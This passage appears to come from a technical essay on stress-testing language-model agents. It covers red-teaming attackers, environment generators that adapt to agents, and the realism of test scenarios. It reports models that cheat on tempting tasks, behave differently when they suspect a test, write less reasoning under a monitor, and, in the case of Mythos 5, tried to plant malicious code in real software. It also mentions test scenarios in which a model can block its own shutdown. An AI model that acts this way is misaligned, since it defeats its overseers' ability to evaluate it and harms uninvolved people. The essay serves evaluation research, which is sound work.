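ASTPrompter caused about five times as many failures as the next best method, with only slightly more surprising text. But the adversary often succeeded by introducing politics, sex or profanity itself. Base models tend to continue in the tone they are given, so some of these failures may be weak evidence about the defender.

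Tests with other models support the same conclusion. An adversary built from Mistral 7B produced average unsafety scores between 0.66 and 0.76 against four different defenders, while one built from TinyLlama scored between 0.06 and 0.07 against the same four. The choice of defender hardly mattered, so the search had apparently found a style of writing that works on base models in general, more than the weaknesses of any particular one.

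Hardy and colleagues varied γ from 0 to 1 to measure the trade-off between failures and likelihood. Lower values produced more failures but also more surprising text. Yet with every method they tested, the least surprising texts caused failures most often. These findings are compatible because ordinary wording can cause failures, but rewarding an adversary only for failures does nothing to keep its wording ordinary. γ sets how much likelihood the tester gives up for a higher failure rate, so no single value is correct in general.

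### A penalty for departing from a reference model

Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, use likelihood in a related way. Their attacker earns a reward for harmful answers and pays a penalty, weighted by β, the further its writing departs from that of a reference model. The ideal attacker would write each prompt x with a probability proportional to

p_ref(x) exp(r(x) / β),

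where p_ref(x) is the prompt's probability under the reference model and r(x) is the average harm score of the answers, from 0 to 1. If β were 0.1, a prompt that always succeeded would gain a factor of about 22,000 over one that never did. The attacker would still write it more often unless the reference model considered it more than 22,000 times less likely.

The penalty is meant to keep prompts natural and readable, and Yun and colleagues do not present it as an estimate of how often anyone would send them. The formula also describes a range of prompts, whereas adaptive stress testing looks for the single most likely failure. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) likewise trains models to produce many different prompts for a given behaviour. A range is more useful to a tester who wants to know about several weaknesses.

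Attackers still tend to settle on a few easy prompts. Active Attacks therefore periodically retrains the target model to refuse the prompts found so far, then restarts the attacker. In one comparison, its prompts succeeded 31% of the time against a model trained to resist an older method, while that method's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained with Active Attacks. The comparison used small chat models answering single prompts, so it does not show how well the method would work on trading agents.

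### What likelihood measures

ASTPrompter uses the average log-probability per token, whereas the adaptive stress testing formula uses the total. These two measures can rank messages in opposite orders. Suppose one supplier's message has 10 tokens with an average log-probability of −2, and another has 40 tokens with an average of −1. The totals are −20 and −40, so the short message is about 485 million times more likely, even though the long one has the higher average.

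Summing a message's token log-probabilities gives the log-probability of that exact text. This total is a poor guide for a search because nearly every extra word lowers it, so it favours very short messages. Averaging over tokens removes this bias, but small differences in the average can mislead because they add up over the whole message. Hardy and colleagues say ASTPrompter barely changed perplexity, citing a log perplexity within 0.6 of untrained Llama's. But a gap of 0.6 per token makes a ten-token text about 400 times less probable.

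An adversary can also raise the average by adding predictable detail. Suppose "a supplier bills a buyer twice" has eight tokens with an average log-probability of −3, for a total of −24. If the generator adds that the supplier's accounting software crashed before recording the first bill, and this takes 12 more tokens with an average of −1, the total falls to −36 but the average rises to −1.8.

Adding a crash to a scenario as the cause of a double bill makes the described event less probable. If a supplier bills twice in one run out of 50, and a crash causes a tenth of these cases, a double bill caused by a crash happens in one run out of 500. The added detail can never make the event more frequent, because every double bill caused by a crash is also a double bill. But it does make the story easier to predict, because a reader expects an explanation next.

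#### Paraphrases

A message's total log-probability is also a poor measure of how likely an event is, because the same event can be worded in many ways. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to report a late payment, each with a log-probability of −20, and only one standard way to report a bankruptcy, with a log-probability of −18. A search that scores single messages would treat the bankruptcy as more likely. Adding the probabilities of all 1,000 wordings gives late payment a log-probability of about −13, which makes it roughly 135 times as likely as the bankruptcy.

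Even a perfect sum over paraphrases would measure only how often the model writes about an event, not how often the event happens. People write about frauds and crashes far more than about invoices that arrive on time, and models learn from that writing. Likelihood measures how expected a wording is in its context, so it can help reject gibberish but cannot replace a count of events.

#### Whose expectations?

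The provocative prompts that people wrote had a log perplexity of 4.28, compared with 3.07 for untrained Llama's own text. This may be partly because the people were trying to cause trouble, and partly because Hardy and colleagues sampled from Llama with settings that favour likely words. Still, a search that minimises perplexity would select text in the model's own style over messages that people wrote.

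The score also depends on which model calculates it, so it can't be read as the frequency of a real event. Texts from the Mistral adversary had an average log perplexity of 2.22 when Qwen 7B was the defender and 3.62 when TinyLlama was. Over ten tokens, that gap makes the text more than a million times less probable under TinyLlama. The comparison is rough because the conversations were not identical and the models divide text into tokens differently.

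Post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, probably makes likelihood less suitable as a disturbance model. A base model's probabilities reflect how often wordings occur in its training text. Training on preferred answers shifts these probabilities towards what a helpful assistant would write, so a fraudulent supplier's message may become less likely even though fraud is no rarer. Preference training had a similar effect on the villains played by OLMo. Mode collapse would make this worse by concentrating probability on a few typical phrasings. A base model is therefore better, but its training text may contain few messages between purchasing agents.

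A tester can calculate the exact likelihood of a disturbance when it is a message from another language-model agent, such as a supplier's. If the tester knows the agent's model, full prompt and sampling settings, the model's token probabilities give the probability of each message in that situation. When the agent reasons privately before it writes, the tester must average over the reasoning it might produce. Testers rarely have this much information about other companies' agents, and the method does not help with outages, price changes or messages from people.

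### Many agents and shared causes

Lee and colleagues assume that disturbances at different times are independent given the simulator's state. In a group of agents, also assuming that simultaneous disturbances are independent can make the most plausible failures look impossible.

Suppose each of the 20 purchasing agents receives its confirmations late in 5% of runs. If the delays are independent, the probability that all 20 are late is about one in 10²⁶, a log-probability of −60. If a single fault in the payment agent causes every delay, all 20 are late in one run out of 20, a log-probability of −3. A search that assumes independence would avoid the shared fault and delay only one or two purchasing agents.

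The tester can fix this by treating the fault as the disturbance and the 20 delays as its consequences. Multiplying the individual probabilities of agents that share a model would be just as misleading.

A language model that reads all the agents' messages in order can account for some of this dependence, because it scores each message given the earlier ones. For example, it assigns a higher probability to a complaint about missing confirmations after three other buyers have made the same complaint. But it cannot account for a fault that no message mentions, or for the buyers all running on the same model, unless the tester includes that information in the prompt.

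### Calibration against real records

The overall probability of failure depends on two things for each situation x: how often it arises and how often the agents then fail. In symbols,

P(failure) = Σ P(x) P(failure | x).

Testers can measure the failure rate in a given situation by repeating it. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) does this for single prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the highest failure probabilities in a small test to forecast what will happen with up to 1,000 times as many queries. Neither method determines how often an invented situation would arise. Text likelihood is supposed to supply this, but Hardy and colleagues did not compare their likelihoods with how often such texts occur in real use.

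Real logs can supply this frequency directly. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, cut them off at a certain point and had a new model write the next response. Because the conversations come from actual use, situations appear roughly as often as they do in practice, so nobody has to estimate their probabilities. The work covered about 1.3 million conversations, according to OpenAI's *Deployment Simulation*.

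The researchers could check these forecasts after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold, the simulation gave a better estimate than the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases. It also beat estimates based on deliberately difficult prompts in all four cases where they could make the comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the simulation predicted the direction of change correctly 92% of the time.

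Public logs may also be good enough for some purposes. OpenAI found that failure rates on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, predicted the rates in its own products well, for failures ranging from common to about 10,000 times rarer. With 100,000 conversations, a failure must occur in about 0.003% of them on average to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

These are the best calibration results so far, but they concern one model's next response to a person. In the invented market, replaying a log would work for the first new message. After that, the other 25 agents might react to the message, and the rest of the log would no longer apply. Few companies have logs of large agent groups, and incident registries can't be used to estimate how often incidents happen.

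A more practical approach is to handle events and their wording separately. The tester uses operating records to estimate how often confirmations are late, and the language model writes the messages that buyers and suppliers might send when one is late. The tester then needs text likelihood only to help choose among wordings of the same event.

The search can still concentrate on rare events if the tester corrects for this afterwards. To do so, the tester weights each result by p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the real probability of the situation and q(x) is its probability in the test. This technique is called importance sampling. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) uses it to estimate how often a model produces a rare output.

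Suppose a tester delays confirmations in 500 of 1,000 runs, and the market fails in 50 of those and in none of the others. If confirmations are really late in one run out of 20, each failure has a weight of 0.05/0.5, or 0.1, and the estimated failure rate is 0.5%. This estimate is much more precise than one from a thousand ordinary runs, which would contain only about five failures. But it is only as accurate as the assumed rate of late confirmations. If they are really late in one run out of 200, the same 50 failures imply a failure rate of 0.05%.

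## Generators that adapt to what agents can learn

A tester who repairs the purchasing agents after each failure soon needs new scenarios, because the agents no longer fail in the old ones. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error from rewards, have worked on a similar problem for years. An agent that trains in a single maze learns only that maze, and random mazes are seldom difficult in an interesting way. In unsupervised environment design, one process creates environments for agents to train in, and their results influence what it creates next. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar shift for language-model agents, from fixed environments to ones that become harder as the agents improve.

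### Regret

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, introduced the framework. A developer supplies an environment with open settings, such as the positions of walls, and the generator chooses the settings. If it chooses at random, it ignores what the agent can already do. If it tries only to lower the agent's score, it may settle on environments that nobody can solve. Dennis and colleagues therefore reward the generator for regret, which MADRID later used to score football positions:

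regret = U(π\*) − U(π),

where U is the return (the total reward from a run), π is the agent in training and π\* is the best possible agent for that environment.

| Environment | Best achievable return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Hard but solvable | 10 | 3 | 7 |

A generator rewarded only for lowering the agent's score will produce unsolvable environments. Rewarding it for maximising regret instead leads to environments that are hard but solvable, so the agent can learn from them.

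Nobody knows the best achievable return in a complex environment, so practical methods rely on substitutes for it, as *TRACED* (2025) points out. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, trains a second agent alongside the first. It estimates regret as the second agent's best return over several attempts minus the first agent's average return. This difference is the reward for both the generator and the second agent. An unsolvable maze gives them no reward, because both agents fail. If faster solutions bring higher returns, the reward is greatest for the easiest maze that only the second agent can solve, so the difficulty rises gradually.

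In a hand-designed labyrinth that no agent had seen in training, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts. Agents trained against a score-lowering generator succeeded in 10%, and agents trained on random mazes in none. In a second, harder maze, PAIRED's agents succeeded in 18% of attempts and the others in none. If PAIRED's training reaches a point where neither side can gain by changing its strategy, the first agent's worst-case regret is guaranteed to be as low as any agent could make it, but training may never reach that point.

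The estimate is too low if the second agent is weak. If that agent scores 5 in the hard environment above, the estimated regret is 2 instead of 7. Luck can also make the estimate too high. Suppose agents score 10 in half of all runs of a scenario and 0 in the rest, whatever they do. The true regret is zero, but the best of four attempts averages about 9.4 and the first agent averages 5, so PAIRED would estimate a regret of 4.4. Language-model agents behave randomly enough to make this a real risk in a market.

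### Replaying and editing environments

Training a generator is hard in itself. Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, avoided it by drawing environments at random and returning to the ones that seemed to teach the agent most. After each run, their method scores the environment by how badly the agent predicted its own future reward, since a large error suggests that it still has something to learn there. The probability of replaying environment i is

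P(i) = (1 − ρ)P_score(i) + ρP_stale(i).

P_score gives more weight to environments with high scores, P_stale gives more weight to those the agent has not visited for a long time, and ρ sets the balance. P_stale is needed because scores become outdated as the agent learns. On 16 video games, this method raised game scores on unseen levels by 28% compared with uniform random selection, and by 76% when combined with a method that alters the images. The improvement appeared only when the formula used both terms.

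Prioritized Level Replay originally had no guarantee like PAIRED's, but *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) showed how to modify it to get one. The replay rule is still in use, for example in *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

A method that only selects from random environments will rarely find an intricate one. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduces ACCEL, which therefore edits environments that already have high estimated regret. In mazes, it adds or removes a few walls or moves the goal, runs the agent in the new maze, and stores the maze if its estimated regret is also high. Starting from empty rooms, ACCEL produced agents that solved 53% of mazes far larger than any they had trained on. Prioritized Level Replay reached 25%, and the other methods failed.

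This works much like mutation in an archive of scenarios, and it depends on similar environments having similar regret. That is plausible for a maze with one wall moved, but less so for a supplier's message with one word changed.

### Learnability in place of regret

Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked what the usual estimates of regret actually measure. In a robot navigation task, they found that the estimates followed the agent's success rate more than its regret, so agents spent much of their training on environments they had already mastered. The researchers replaced the estimates with learnability,

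p(1 − p),

where p is the agent's success rate in an environment. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 90% of the time and zero when it always succeeds or always fails.

Their method tries the agent on thousands of random environments and trains it partly on those with the highest learnability. The resulting agents were more robust than those trained with Prioritized Level Replay or ACCEL on several navigation tasks. In one of these tasks, the researchers could calculate something close to true regret by using only environments they knew to be solvable. Choosing environments by this measure worked about as well as choosing them by learnability, so the weakness seems to be in the estimates of regret rather than in the idea of using regret.

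However, learnability is a poor guide for testing. If a market scenario is solvable but the real agents fail in every run, its learnability is zero, so a generator that maximises learnability would discard it. Ranking scenarios by true regret would put it near the top, and it may be the most important one for someone deciding whether to deploy the agents.

### Choosing environments and co-players together

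How difficult a multi-agent scenario is depends on who else is present. An order system that accepts repeated orders does little harm if all 20 buyers wait patiently for their confirmations, and a stale price is harmless if the supplier honours it. Samvelyan, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *MAESTRO*, illustrate this with a table of an agent's regret in four environments against three possible opponents:

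| Opponent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.325 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.325 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.30 | |

A generator that picks the environment and the opponent separately, each by its average regret, chooses environment 3 and opponent C, which together give a regret of 0.4. The worst combination is environment 1 with opponent A, which gives 0.6, although neither has an especially high average regret.

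MAESTRO searches for combinations of opponent and environment on which the agent has high regret. It uses frozen earlier versions of the agent as opponents and keeps a separate list of high-regret environments for each one. If the opponents kept learning, the stored regrets would become outdated. In laser tag and car racing, MAESTRO's agents did better than agents trained with six combinations of existing methods that chose environments and opponents separately. They also beat agents trained only on the test arena or track, which MAESTRO's agents had never seen.

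Both games have two players, and MAESTRO's theory covers only games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. A market has many more possible mixes of agents. If each of the five suppliers could be honest or follow one of the six uncooperative strategies described earlier, there would be 462 mixes of suppliers. Trying each mix once with the 12 scenarios in the market's archive would take 5,544 runs and up to 7.2 million model calls. A generator would have to learn from a small fraction of these runs which mixes to focus on.

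### Environments written by language models

The methods above vary settings that a programmer has defined. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), a language model writes the environments themselves. The model reads descriptions of tasks that a simulated robot has learned or failed to learn, proposes a new one, and writes code for the simulated world, the reward and a check for success. A second prompt filters out tasks that are too similar to earlier ones. The robot then trains on the new task, and if the robot fails, the model may rewrite the environment to make the task easier.

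In one run the robot learned 16 tasks and failed to learn six. After the robot had crossed a bridge with gaps and another with moving segments, the model combined the two, and the robot learned that task as well. After the robot failed to push a box to a target on a moving platform, later platform tasks left out the pushing. This is sensible for teaching, but a tester would want the generator to examine the failure more closely. The success checks matched people's verdicts only 72.7% of the time. Each task had its own specialised agent, so the experiment provides no evidence that skills carried over between tasks.

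Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, applied the idea to language-model agents that use tools. Their generator is itself a language model in training, and its reward is

R = exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²),

where p̂ is the agent's measured success rate on a batch of tasks and β sets how quickly the reward falls away from 50%. This reward peaks at the same point as learnability. The agent's success rate on the generated tasks started at 14% and then stayed between roughly 40% and 60% for most of the training, while the tasks came to require longer answers.

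The agent, a small Qwen model with seven billion parameters, also improved on outside benchmarks. Its score rose from 14.2% to 54.5% on single steps of household tasks and from 7.0% to 41.8% on calling software functions, but only from 14.3% to 16.6% on travel planning. The best measure of what adapting the difficulty added is GenEnv's 12.3% lead over a version that also produced fresh tasks throughout but used an untrained generator.

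In *COvolve* (Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.2 writes both the environments and the programs that act in them as Python code. In each round, the model proposes several harder environments, and COvolve keeps the one where the current programs score lowest. Selecting for the lowest score brings back the problem of unsolvable environments, so the researchers had to restrict the model to prewritten functions that guarantee a solution exists. A market generator that selected this way would need similar rules, for example that enough stock is always available somewhere.

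COvolve also addresses forgetting, where a program written for the newest environment often does worse in older ones. It keeps all the programs and chooses among them at random, with probabilities set to maximize the average result in the environment where that average is lowest. Suppose an old program succeeds in 100% of runs in an old environment and 20% in a new one, while a new program succeeds in 40% and 90%. Using the old program 38% of the time gives a success rate of 63% in both environments, whereas the new program alone would succeed only 40% of the time in the old one.

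In a simulated town that COvolve had not used, the mixture scored 0.71 out of 1 and the latest program alone scored 0.62. These averages come from two runs, so chance could explain the difference. On three unseen maze tasks, both scored perfectly, but those mazes were much easier than the generated ones.

### Separating training from testing

An agent trained against a generator practises on the kinds of scenarios that generator tends to produce, and may do well only on those. The Llama model retrained in *Rainbow Teaming* resisted stored prompts far better than new ones, so good results on the training generator's scenarios are weak evidence that an agent is safe to deploy.

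This applies even if nobody changes the model's internals. When a tester rewords the purchasing agents' instructions after each failure until the market passes, the failed scenarios have served as training data. The tester needs other scenarios for the final check and should not look at their results until the repairs are finished.

Rutherford and colleagues propose a stricter test than the usual handful of hand-designed environments. They draw 10,000 new solvable environments, run the agent ten times in each, and select those where it did worst. They then run the agent again in the selected environments and report only these new results. As in an archive, the rerun is needed because some environments are selected only because the agent was unlucky there. Without it, an agent with a 90% chance of success in every environment would appear to succeed 60% of the time or less in the worst 1%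 of them.

Their new environments still come from the same random process as the training ones. To find out whether market agents have learned anything general, a tester could keep reconstructed incidents and scenarios from a second generator, built on another model family, out of training and use them only for testing. The second generator also helps if the first shares faults with the agents it trains.

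### Regret when agents have different goals

With several agents, the best return an agent can achieve depends on what the others do. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that must cooperate with unfamiliar teammates and share a single reward with them. It measures regret separately for each teammate, as the return that the teammate's ideal partner would achieve minus the return that the agent in training achieves with that teammate.

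Even when agents share a reward, zero regret may be impossible. In one of their examples, two agents each grab one of two objects at the same moment and succeed only if they choose different ones. One possible teammate always takes the first object and another always takes the second. An agent that doesn't know which teammate it has must have some regret with at least one of them. If it chooses at random, it fails half the time with either teammate.

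A generator that maximises this kind of regret can also produce saboteurs. For example, a supplier might deliver only to buyers who include a secret word in their first message. Its ideal partner knows the word and gets everything it orders, while a normal buyer gets nothing, so regret is very high even though no normal buyer could have done better. ROTATE counters this by also rewarding teammates for being good partners in the situations that the agent in training actually reaches. To earn that reward, the supplier would have to remain willing to trade with a buyer whose first message lacked the word. In two simple cooperative games, agents trained this way did better with unfamiliar teammates than agents trained with earlier methods.

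Buyers and suppliers do not share a reward. Suppose a buyer values a box of paper at 10 and it costs the supplier 4. At a price of 5, the buyer gains 5 and the supplier 1. At a price of 9, the gains are reversed. No price gives both of them 5, so there is no single best return to use in calculating regret. Adding the two gains does not identify a best price either, because the total is 6 at both prices. Rutherford and colleagues had a related problem with four robots that each had their own destination. They added up the robots' separate learnability scores, and left true regret out of the comparison because they could not easily measure it.

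One possible solution is to calculate each agent's regret separately while the others keep behaving as they did, but this can miss failures that occur only in groups. Suppose confirmations are late, and each of the 20 purchasing agents gains 10 if they all wait and 4 if they all order again. An agent that waits while the other 19 order again gains only 2, because they take the stock. When all 20 order again, none of them could do better by changing its own behaviour, so each agent's regret is zero, even though the group gains 120 less than if all had waited. Replacing all 20 at once with the careful scripted buyers would reveal this loss, provided those buyers wait.

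## Whether generated scenarios look real

A purchasing agent may recognize that it is in a simulation, which researchers call evaluation awareness. It may then wait for a late confirmation, even though it would order again in a real market, and the run passes however well the generator chose the situation. To judge whether a scenario is realistic, a tester needs to know whether the agents believe it, whether its events could happen, and whether the run looks like real use.

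How real a scenario looks can differ from how realistic it is. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents really happened, but an agent that met it in a scenario would probably think it was made up. A simulated market run can read like an ordinary day's trading even though a supplier ships paper across an ocean in an hour. The likelihood of a scenario's text doesn't establish whether the scenario looks real or is realistic.

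### How suspicion hides failures and creates them

The usual worry is that agents behave better when they suspect they are being tested. Hobbhahn (2025) reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that models did more covert harm when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less when researchers added it.

A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that some newer models react strongly to being told they are in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task designed to tempt a model into cheating and added one line saying that the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the result very tentative because the work took a couple of days and the comparison used a single task. Fable 5.2 also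 hardly ever cheated on most other tasks designed to tempt it, but it did cheat on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had a loophole. Scenarios that look like traps may therefore make an agent seem more honest than it is.

Suspicion of being tested can also make agents look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations from real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the information was correct. The agent's guess about the purpose of the test may be what matters. For example, a purchasing agent that thinks the test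 measures restocking speed might repeat orders it would otherwise hold back, and the tester would record a failure that might never occur in real use.

Testers should not dismiss a failure just because the agent thought nothing was real. During a security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in software belonging to real people uninvolved in the test. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

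### What human raters find plausible

Petrova and Burden (2026), in *Pressure Reveals Character*, collected 904 scenarios for testing single models. The scenarios came from Bloom, Petri and human writers, and people filtered the machine-written ones for realism. Five raters with specialist knowledge of AI then scored each of 100 scenarios on a scale from 1 to 5. They averaged 3.86 for plausibility (how likely the situation is in real use) and 3.91 for naturalness (how realistic the exchange feels).

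Petrova and Burden also give an overall realism score of 4.10, but it includes clarity, importance and fit with the behaviour under test, which all scored above 4. An obviously artificial scenario could score well on those three. They attribute the lower plausibility score to deliberate attacks, such as prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, which ordinary users seldom send.

A score of 3.86 is hard to interpret without knowing how real conversations would score. Unfiltered output from a generator would probably score lower. A plausible market scenario can also stop looking real once it is running, for instance if a supplier quotes a price at step 5 and denies it at step 9.

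### Unrealistic tools and replies

Petri's auditor has to invent many such details, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, found that it often did this badly. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model working as a research assistant at an AI company would sabotage safety research. Without enough guidance, the auditor could give the target model suspiciously convenient tools, return obviously fake results or play an unconvincing user. The researchers therefore studied how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, communicates with its model, and gave the target model a detailed system prompt and a fixed set of tools modelled on Claude Code.

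Souly and colleagues separate environment-driven awareness, which comes from faults in the simulation, from task-driven awareness, which comes from what the agent has to do. To measure the effect of the environment alone, they took ordinary tasks from AISI's own use of Claude Code and repeated them in the simulation. Models then saw a simulated run next to a real one and had to say which was the test. The best model was right 62% of the time, and most did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. In the sabotage scenarios, however, the models could usually tell that they were being tested, often because the situation was sensitive and the stakes were high.

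A test can still be valid when the task itself makes agents suspect they are being tested, because they should be just as suspicious if they face the same task in real use. The problem is greatest for dangerous situations that agents have not yet encountered outside tests.

Pressure to find misconduct made some scenarios stranger. The auditor had instructions to look for misalignment, and it sometimes changed harmless tasks to fit that goal. In one case, it turned a task about improving a model's mathematics into one about teaching models to solve students' homework instead of helping the students learn, and some models refused. A search that rewards a scenario generator for every failure it finds creates the same kind of pressure.

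### Petri 2.0's classifier and rewritten seeds

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0*, released in January 2026, added a realism classifier as one of two measures to keep the target model from recognizing a test by its environment. The classifier is a model that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it and sends it back for a rewrite if it looks implausible. It is supposed to allow oddities that the test needs, such as conflicting goals, but the line between these and flaws is not always clear, and it sometimes makes mistakes.

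The developers also rewrote the seed instructions by hand. They added specific names, places and background, removed explicit hints that nobody was supervising the agent, and moved opportunities for misconduct to later in the conversation, among more ordinary work.

For Claude models, the median drop in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier, 21.7% with the new seeds and 47.3% with both. These are relative drops, so a model that had voiced suspicion in 30% of runs would still do so in about 16% with both changes. Most models misbehaved about as often as before, but several took fewer drastic steps on their own initiative. When the developers read the transcripts, they found that some models had probably just missed the better-hidden opportunities.

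Making a scenario more realistic can therefore also hide a failure. In the invented market, a program should check that the payment agent opened the duplicate bill before counting the run as a pass.

### The realism win rate

Counting how often a model mentions a test misses any suspicion that it does not write down. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, instead measured how well a judge model can tell tests from real use. The judge reads one transcript of each kind and chooses the more realistic. After it has compared a test transcript with N real ones, the realism win rate is

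W = (comparisons in which the judge chose the test transcript) / N.

A rate near 50% means the judge cannot tell the two apart, and a rate of zero means it always can. Asking the judge to assess transcripts one at a time worked less well, because it sometimes confidently labelled real coding sessions as tests.

The main experiment used five debugging tasks, each with a test that no legitimate fix could pass and a user who asked the agent not to change the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 served as auditor, target and judge, and each task ran ten times. When the auditor invented everything, the realism win rate was 4.6%. When it could draw on real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the rate rose to 32.8%.

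The agent's rate of cheating did not change significantly. But with 50 runs per set-up, the experiment could have missed a change of almost 20 percentage points if the rate was near 50%. Slater and colleagues did find lower reward-hacking scores in some tests with a real codebase, so the effect probably depends on the models and the task.

In its written reasons, the judge described tests with real materials as "too clean" much less often. It also mentioned unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It mentioned inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because the auditor had a more complicated environment to keep track of.

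Real materials helped little in a more dramatic scenario, in which an agent learns that a new version will replace it and has a chance to block the shutdown. With the original seed, the win rate stayed near zero even with real materials. A more detailed seed raised the win rate to 15.0%, and adding real materials to that seed raised it only to 19.3%.

A low win rate may partly reflect the judge's bias against unusual events, which stress scenarios contain by design. When Kissane and colleagues had the judge compare real transcripts with each other, it tended to pick conversations with harmful requests as the tests. Two Claude models also raised the possibility of a test in about 1% of their replies to real harmful requests. The win rate depends heavily on the real transcripts used for comparison, too. Kissane and colleagues used two sets of only 25 to 30 transcripts each, and one set came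 entirely from the first author's coding sessions.

### Critique refinement and real coding tools

A later method, critique refinement, makes similar comparisons during the test. The auditor drafts its next action, and the target model comments on how realistic it looks. The auditor revises the draft, and the target model chooses between the new version and the best one so far. Several chains of these revisions can run in parallel, and their winners then compete in a knockout contest.

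With two rounds in each of four chains, the win rate tripled for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, and stated evaluation awareness fell by about half. Scores for concerning behaviour rose slightly for the two Claude models and fell slightly for GPT-5.5, so greater realism does not consistently raise or lower these scores. Because the target model both chose the actions and judged the win rate, some of the gain may reflect that model's particular preferences. Early experiments with other models as judges also showed improvements.

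The method requires a lot of computing power, because each further gain of the same size multiplies the amount needed. The developers also tried using a similar amount of computing power on much longer tests that let the auditor go back and try again. The worst branch of these tests showed more concerning behaviour than critique refinement did, but even the most realistic branch looked less real than the tests from critique refinement. Longer tests seem better for finding as many failures as possible, and critique refinement for learning how an agent behaves when it has less reason to suspect a test.

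For coding agents, a more direct solution is to run the target inside the software that people actually use. A tool called DISH places it in Claude Code, Codex CLI or Gemini CLI, which supply the real system prompt, tools and automatic reminders. The auditor still writes the user's messages and the tools' results. DISH raised the win rate for all five models tested. Combining it with critique refinement gave the highest rate for each model, though still below 50%. DISH alone hardly changed stated awareness or behaviour.

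The equivalent for the invented market would be to run the purchasing agents in their normal software, connected to a copy of the ordering system. Testers with suitable logs can also start from real situations. Williams and colleagues did this with conversations, partly to make models less likely to suspect a test.

### Suspicion in late 2026

UK AISI warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several of the properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs of one pre-release test that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend.

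A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it or acting on it. To see whether test awareness affected Mythos 5.2's decisions, Anthropic examined the model's internal activity. It found signs linking that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% for the older Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how much.

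Stated suspicion has not risen in every new model. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, an evaluation group, found it in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may be less suspicious, or it may just write less about its suspicions.

It is becoming harder to tell whether a model that states no suspicion of a scenario has none or just doesn't write it down. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra can solve, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI also found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew that a monitor was watching. Counts of stated suspicion have always been a minimum for how often models are suspicious, and they may now miss more cases than they used to.

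### Suspicion in a group of agents

These studies concern single target agents, and none measured how suspicion arises or spreads among interacting agents. Simple calculations suggest that both could matter.

Suppose each reply a model invents has a 0.1% chance of contradicting something the reader knows. In a test with 60 replies, the chance of at least one contradiction is about 6%. If an auditor had to invent a reply to each of the invented market's 1,300 actions, the chance would be 73%. If a program kept the records and models played only the five suppliers, the models would write at most 250 messages and the chance would fall to 22%.

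Simulated participants can also contradict each other. Two suppliers might give different dates for the same port strike, and a buyer that hears from both could notice. Giving every persona the same list of facts would prevent this, but real suppliers sometimes disagree or make mistakes, so perfect agreement could also look suspicious.

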